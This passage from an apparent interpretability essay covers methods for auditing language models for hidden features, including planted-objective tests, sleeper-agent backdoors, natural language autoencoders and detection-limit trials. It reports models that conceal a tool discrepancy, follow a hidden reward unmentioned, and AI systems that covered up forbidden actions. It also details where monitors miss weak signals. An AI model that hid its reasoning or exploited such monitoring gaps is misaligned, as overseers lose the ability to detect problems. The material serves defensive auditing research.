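If A is "dog" and B is "labrador", B is never active without A. Then $M$ is zero, the left side is 1, and the pair fails unless the two directions are identical.

The test is easy to pass, so a pass means little. For example, a latent that is active on 1% of tokens with a value of 5 has an average of 0.05. If it reaches 0.1 on a single token where A is inactive, the left side of the inequality falls to −1, and the inequality then holds for every angle. A violation is therefore a strong sign that something is wrong, provided that the sample includes enough occurrences of B.

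Besides the failures on French text and code, Dorrell found failing pairs on German Wikipedia, but none on English Wikipedia. Failures also became more common as Dorrell applied the dictionary to layers further from the one it was trained on.

The failing pairs show how a latent's label can stop applying in other kinds of text. In French text, a latent for French loan words was active so widely that it was on wherever a latent for words like "as" was. In code, a latent that represents islands and beaches in ordinary English was active inside nested indentation. An auditor who relied on the English labels could misread both latents.

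Transcripts of long agent tasks, full of code and tool output, may be just as far from a dictionary's training text, so it would be sensible to run the test on them before reading any latents. But Dorrell tested only pairs and small sets of latents, and a dictionary can pass every pairwise test and still lack a weak feature, because the test covers only latents the dictionary has. The theory doesn't cover TopK dictionaries, so for those an auditor could at most compare how many pairs fail on the audit transcripts with how many fail on the training text.

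### Searching the residual with a second dictionary

A dictionary that drops a weak feature can still reconstruct its stronger competitors, so subtracting the reconstruction leaves the weak feature in the residual without them. In the example with coefficients of 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1, TopK with $k = 4$ leaves a residual that contains only the weakest feature. A second dictionary trained on such residuals could give that feature a latent and select it easily. But real residuals also contain errors from the dictionary's estimates of the strong features' directions and strengths.

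Wu and Che built an audit around a version of this idea. They began with a *reference atlas*, a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents trained on four models at once. To audit a fifth model, they ran all five on the same text, calculated the latents $z$ from the four reference models, and fitted a matrix $D$ that predicts the fifth model's activation $h$ from those latents. The residual is

$$r = h - Dz$$

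and the second dictionary learns from $r$. The latents don't depend on the fifth model at all, so $r$ contains whatever the other four models' features can't predict, whether it is weak or strong. This differs from the residual of a model's own dictionary.

To create a test with known answers, they used small fine-tuning adapters to plant three objectives in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They trained the second dictionary on transcripts that showed the objective and matched transcripts that didn't, then ranked its latents by how much more active they were on the first group.

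A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three random seeds on each of the two models. On Mistral, the best latent for the objective ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Wu and Che attribute the difference to competition, because features shared with the reference models never take up places in the second dictionary. Suppressing the top six directions during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero in every case, but sometimes made the answers generic.

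This is good evidence that removing shared structure first makes a new feature easier to find, but weaker evidence about weak features. The models expressed the planted objectives on all the audit prompts, so anyone reading the transcripts would have noticed the mousse. The other methods also had relevant latents, at ranks 12 and 9, so an auditor who read the top 20 would have seen them. Ranking the latents required two groups of transcripts, so the auditor already had to know which prompts brought out the behaviour.

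The second dictionary also found features that nobody had planted. When Qwen was outside the reference panel, its residual contained a cluster of latents about emergency powers, closing down media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that play down individual rights. Suppressing the cluster reduced Qwen's refusal rate on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, it reduced the share of answers framed around public order from 100% to 42%. It had essentially no effect on a hundred prompts about mathematics, recipes and other unrelated subjects.

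That result depends on the panel of reference models. Wu and Che point out that a panel that included models with more similar backgrounds might have absorbed the same framing. A behaviour that all the reference models share would not stand out either. This may be true of sycophancy, if training on human approval encourages it in all of them.

An auditor who has only a model's own dictionary can still train a second dictionary on the first one's residual, but some of the same problems are likely to recur. Like the auxiliary loss for dead latents, this training favours the largest patterns in the residual. It also cannot recover a fully absorbed feature, because such a feature leaves nothing in the residual.

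### Measuring a detection limit

An auditor can also measure how weak a signal can be before the audit misses it, which none of the checks so far does. The auditor adds known signals of different strengths and counts how many the audit finds at each strength. Laboratories test chemical instruments similarly, using samples that contain known amounts of a substance.

The auditor, or preferably a colleague, would pick a set of directions and several strengths, such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the activation's length. The colleague would add these signals at chosen tokens while the model runs, and mix the results with untouched runs. The auditor would do the whole audit, including reading labels and deciding what to investigate, without knowing which runs were altered. Afterwards, they would plot the share of signals found against signal strength.

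The shape of the curve depends on why the dictionary misses signals. In the invented model from the first section, with $k = 10$ and a latent for every feature, a signal on one token survives selection 46% of the time at any strength below 5 and always above 5. A JumpReLU dictionary with thresholds of 0.5 would keep nothing below 0.5 and everything above it. If a fifth of the directions had no latent, either curve would level off at about 80%, even for strong signals. Real curves would be smoother, but one that levels off well below 100% suggests unlearned or unrecognised features, and one that rises only at high strengths suggests thresholds or competition.

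A weak signal is also more likely to survive somewhere in a reply when more tokens carry it. If the same signal appears on five tokens that compete independently, it survives on at least one 95% of the time. An auditor would then usually have a chance to see it by reading every token, but might miss it by averaging over the reply.

The number of trials limits what the auditor can conclude. If the audit misses a fraction $p$ of signals, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

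$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 trials produce no misses, the miss rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes only 59 trials without a miss, which makes it practical to test several strengths.

The trials have to be independent. If the 300 trials consist of ten directions added to 30 texts each, and the audit either always finds a given direction or never does, there are effectively only ten trials. A perfect score is then compatible with missing up to 26% of directions. The untouched runs are also needed to measure false alarms, because an auditor who flags everything would find every signal.

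The biggest difficulty is that added signals may not resemble natural ones. A random direction almost certainly has no latent of its own, so the test would mostly show that the dictionary doesn't represent features the model doesn't have. Adding the direction of an existing latent assumes that training has already succeeded. Both kinds of signal also lack the features that would naturally occur alongside them. If the dictionary has absorbed deception into its "sales pitch" latent, adding a deception signal to random tokens won't reveal the absorption.

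Wu and Che planted behaviours by fine-tuning, which is closer to how a real problem might arise. Their work is close to a detection-limit test, but they planted each objective at only one strength, which was high. A simple way to extend it would be to multiply an adapter's weights by 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1, although the behaviour might not weaken in proportion.

A known direction can also be a poor substitute for an unknown one. Harabor and colleagues steered their 16 models along a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This switched off the backdoors no better than random directions did. A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but an auditor wouldn't normally know the trigger. The experiment tested control rather than detection, but it shows why success with one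 set of signals may not carry over to another.

Weakening real signals may be a better option. Let $w$ be a direction of length one that separates sycophantic from ordinary replies, and let $b$ be the average of $w \cdot x$ on the ordinary ones. The auditor can then replace each activation in a sycophantic reply with

$$x' = x - (1 - s)\,(w \cdot x - b)\,w$$

At $s = 1$ the activation is unchanged, and at $s = 0$ the excess along $w$ is gone. The signal stays on its natural tokens, alongside the features it normally occurs with, so absorption can still occur. This method requires labelled examples and covers only one direction, and other signs of sycophancy remain in the text. To see how much these signs contribute, the auditor would have to compare detection at higher $s$ with detection at $s = 0$.

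The 1% applies only to signals like the ones the auditor used, at the same strengths and on similar text. It doesn't mean there is less than a 1% chance that the model is hiding something.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

Other tools may notice what a dictionary missed, especially if they fail in different ways. The activation verbalizer that pointed to unspoken thoughts about a grader in the previous case studies is half of a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description. The reconstructor, which contains only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation. They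 train together to minimise

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. There are no latents, so no fixed list can lack an entry for a feature.

Anthropic used an NLA in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of 491, the correct answer. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Deception appeared in them only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis using SAE latents also showed that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

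In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often, so the descriptions had captured information that affected its choice.

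NLA explanations also often get a text's theme right but include false details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several nearby tokens, so they put more trust in repeated claims. This is reasonable, but it gives less weight to brief signals, such as the mentions of deception in the rigged calculator test, which appeared at just one token.

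Sampling can also miss brief signals. To test for evaluation awareness, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned being tested. This rule produced two apparent false alarms in 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. But if a signal appears on only five tokens of a 2,000-token transcript, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 12% chance of including at least one of them.

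The training objective also favours strong signals, as it does in an SAE. NLAs scale every activation to a length of one and explain 60% to 80% of the variance. Suppose the total variance is 0.5 and a description captures 70% of it, leaving an error of 0.15. A weak feature with a coefficient of 0.1, at right angles to everything else, contributes 0.01 to that error. Mentioning it would reduce the error by less than 7%, and using the same words to describe something else might reduce it more. The verbalizer is also first trained to summarize the text, which probably encourages it to describe the subject rather than the model's attitude towards it.

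An NLA and a dictionary can therefore miss the same weak feature for similar reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between the two. Such agreement is useful evidence that a feature is real, but much weaker evidence that there are no features that both missed.

### The model's own neurons

In late 2026 several researchers returned to reading a model's neurons directly. Each neuron, a unit in one of the model's MLP blocks, adds a fixed vector to the model's running activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. This method needs no trained dictionary, and it leaves no residual because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the block's output. It doesn't cover what the attention layers contribute.

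In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adds the name "John" both on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John, so an auditor relying on that description would not recognise what the neuron does.

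*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

Reading neurons is also biased towards strong signals. Shone and Dunlap choose neurons partly from the passages that activate them most, so they could miss a neuron whose weak activations mean something different from its strong ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but notes that the figure depends on how weak the included activations are. Among strong activations in smaller samples, the share without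 arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%.

Some of this work also discards weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse enough to study directly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the first paper's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9% in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token. But a feature that changes one decision in 10,000 could be among those 92% without affecting the average loss. An auditor who filters neurons this way reintroduces competition by size, although all the original values are still available, so the auditor can lower the cutoff later without retraining anything.

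Describing a neuron's output can introduce a further bias. Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction into words by estimating its effect on the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages this effect over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. Either average could misrepresent a neuron whose effect is unusual in the situation the auditor cares about.

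Finding a relevant neuron or latent also doesn't show that the model uses it. In an experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five latents with similar-looking descriptions. One group, for a question about the colour of a sapphire, had three latents that all seemed related to blue. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt when the researchers suppressed it. So an auditor has to intervene on a candidate before calling it decision-relevant.

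### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before its last round of training can compare it with the current model to find changes that would be hard to see in either one alone. A feature that is equally strong in both versions cancels out, however strong it is. Suppose a weak neuron's average activation rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while a strong one's rises from 9 to 9.2. Both rise by 0.2, but the weak neuron's activation triples, so it stands out if the auditor ranks changes by proportion and not if the auditor ranks them by size.

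Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original. The models included some with backdoors and some that had picked up broader misbehaviour from narrow training. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of the methods used only the weights, so they didn't need a prompt that triggers the behaviour, whereas most of the other checks work only on inputs where the signal is present.

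They also report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired earlier. A neuron's description can therefore still be accurate even though the model now uses that neuron in new situations. Most of the methods they tested for unlearning hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. An auditor who checked only the model's answers would probably miss this.

Comparing two versions of a model can't reveal a problem they share. If the model became sycophantic before the earlier version was saved, the difference between the two might be close to zero. Wu and Che's reference panel has the same weakness on a larger scale.

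### How Anthropic now divides its effort

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into parts and describing how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main areas are monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

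Lindsey gives practical reasons for moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, described a similar move a year earlier.

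A dictionary doesn't have to be complete for an investigation of one incident, because investigators know where to look and can test each explanation against the transcript. Monitoring is more demanding, because the absence of an alert has to be evidence that there is no problem. Measuring what existing tools miss becomes more important if fewer people work on complete decompositions.

### What an audit report should state

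Wu and Che recommend that reports on their method describe the reference panel, how the auditors built the prompts and selected features, what interventions they tried and what side effects these had. For an audit that relies on a dictionary, a reader would also need to know:

- the dictionary's layer, width, L0, selection rule and training text, and whether the audit transcripts resemble that text;
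- how the model's behaviour changed when it ran on the reconstruction, for the inputs under investigation;
- whether the auditors searched the residual, and with what method;
- the share of added signals they found at each strength, with the number of separate directions, the number of trials and the rate of false alarms;
- whether they read every token, a sample or an average;
- which other tools they used, and where those tools disagreed with the dictionary.

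With this information, auditors can report a much more precise conclusion than "we found no signs of deception". For example, they might write that they found no signs of deception in 2,000 customer conversations, and that in blind trials they detected 95% of added signals whose length was 5% of the activation's, but only half of those at 2%. They should add that they tested 60 directions, with each faint signal lying along just one, and that they don't know how the audit would perform on a signal spread over many directions or absorbed into another latent.
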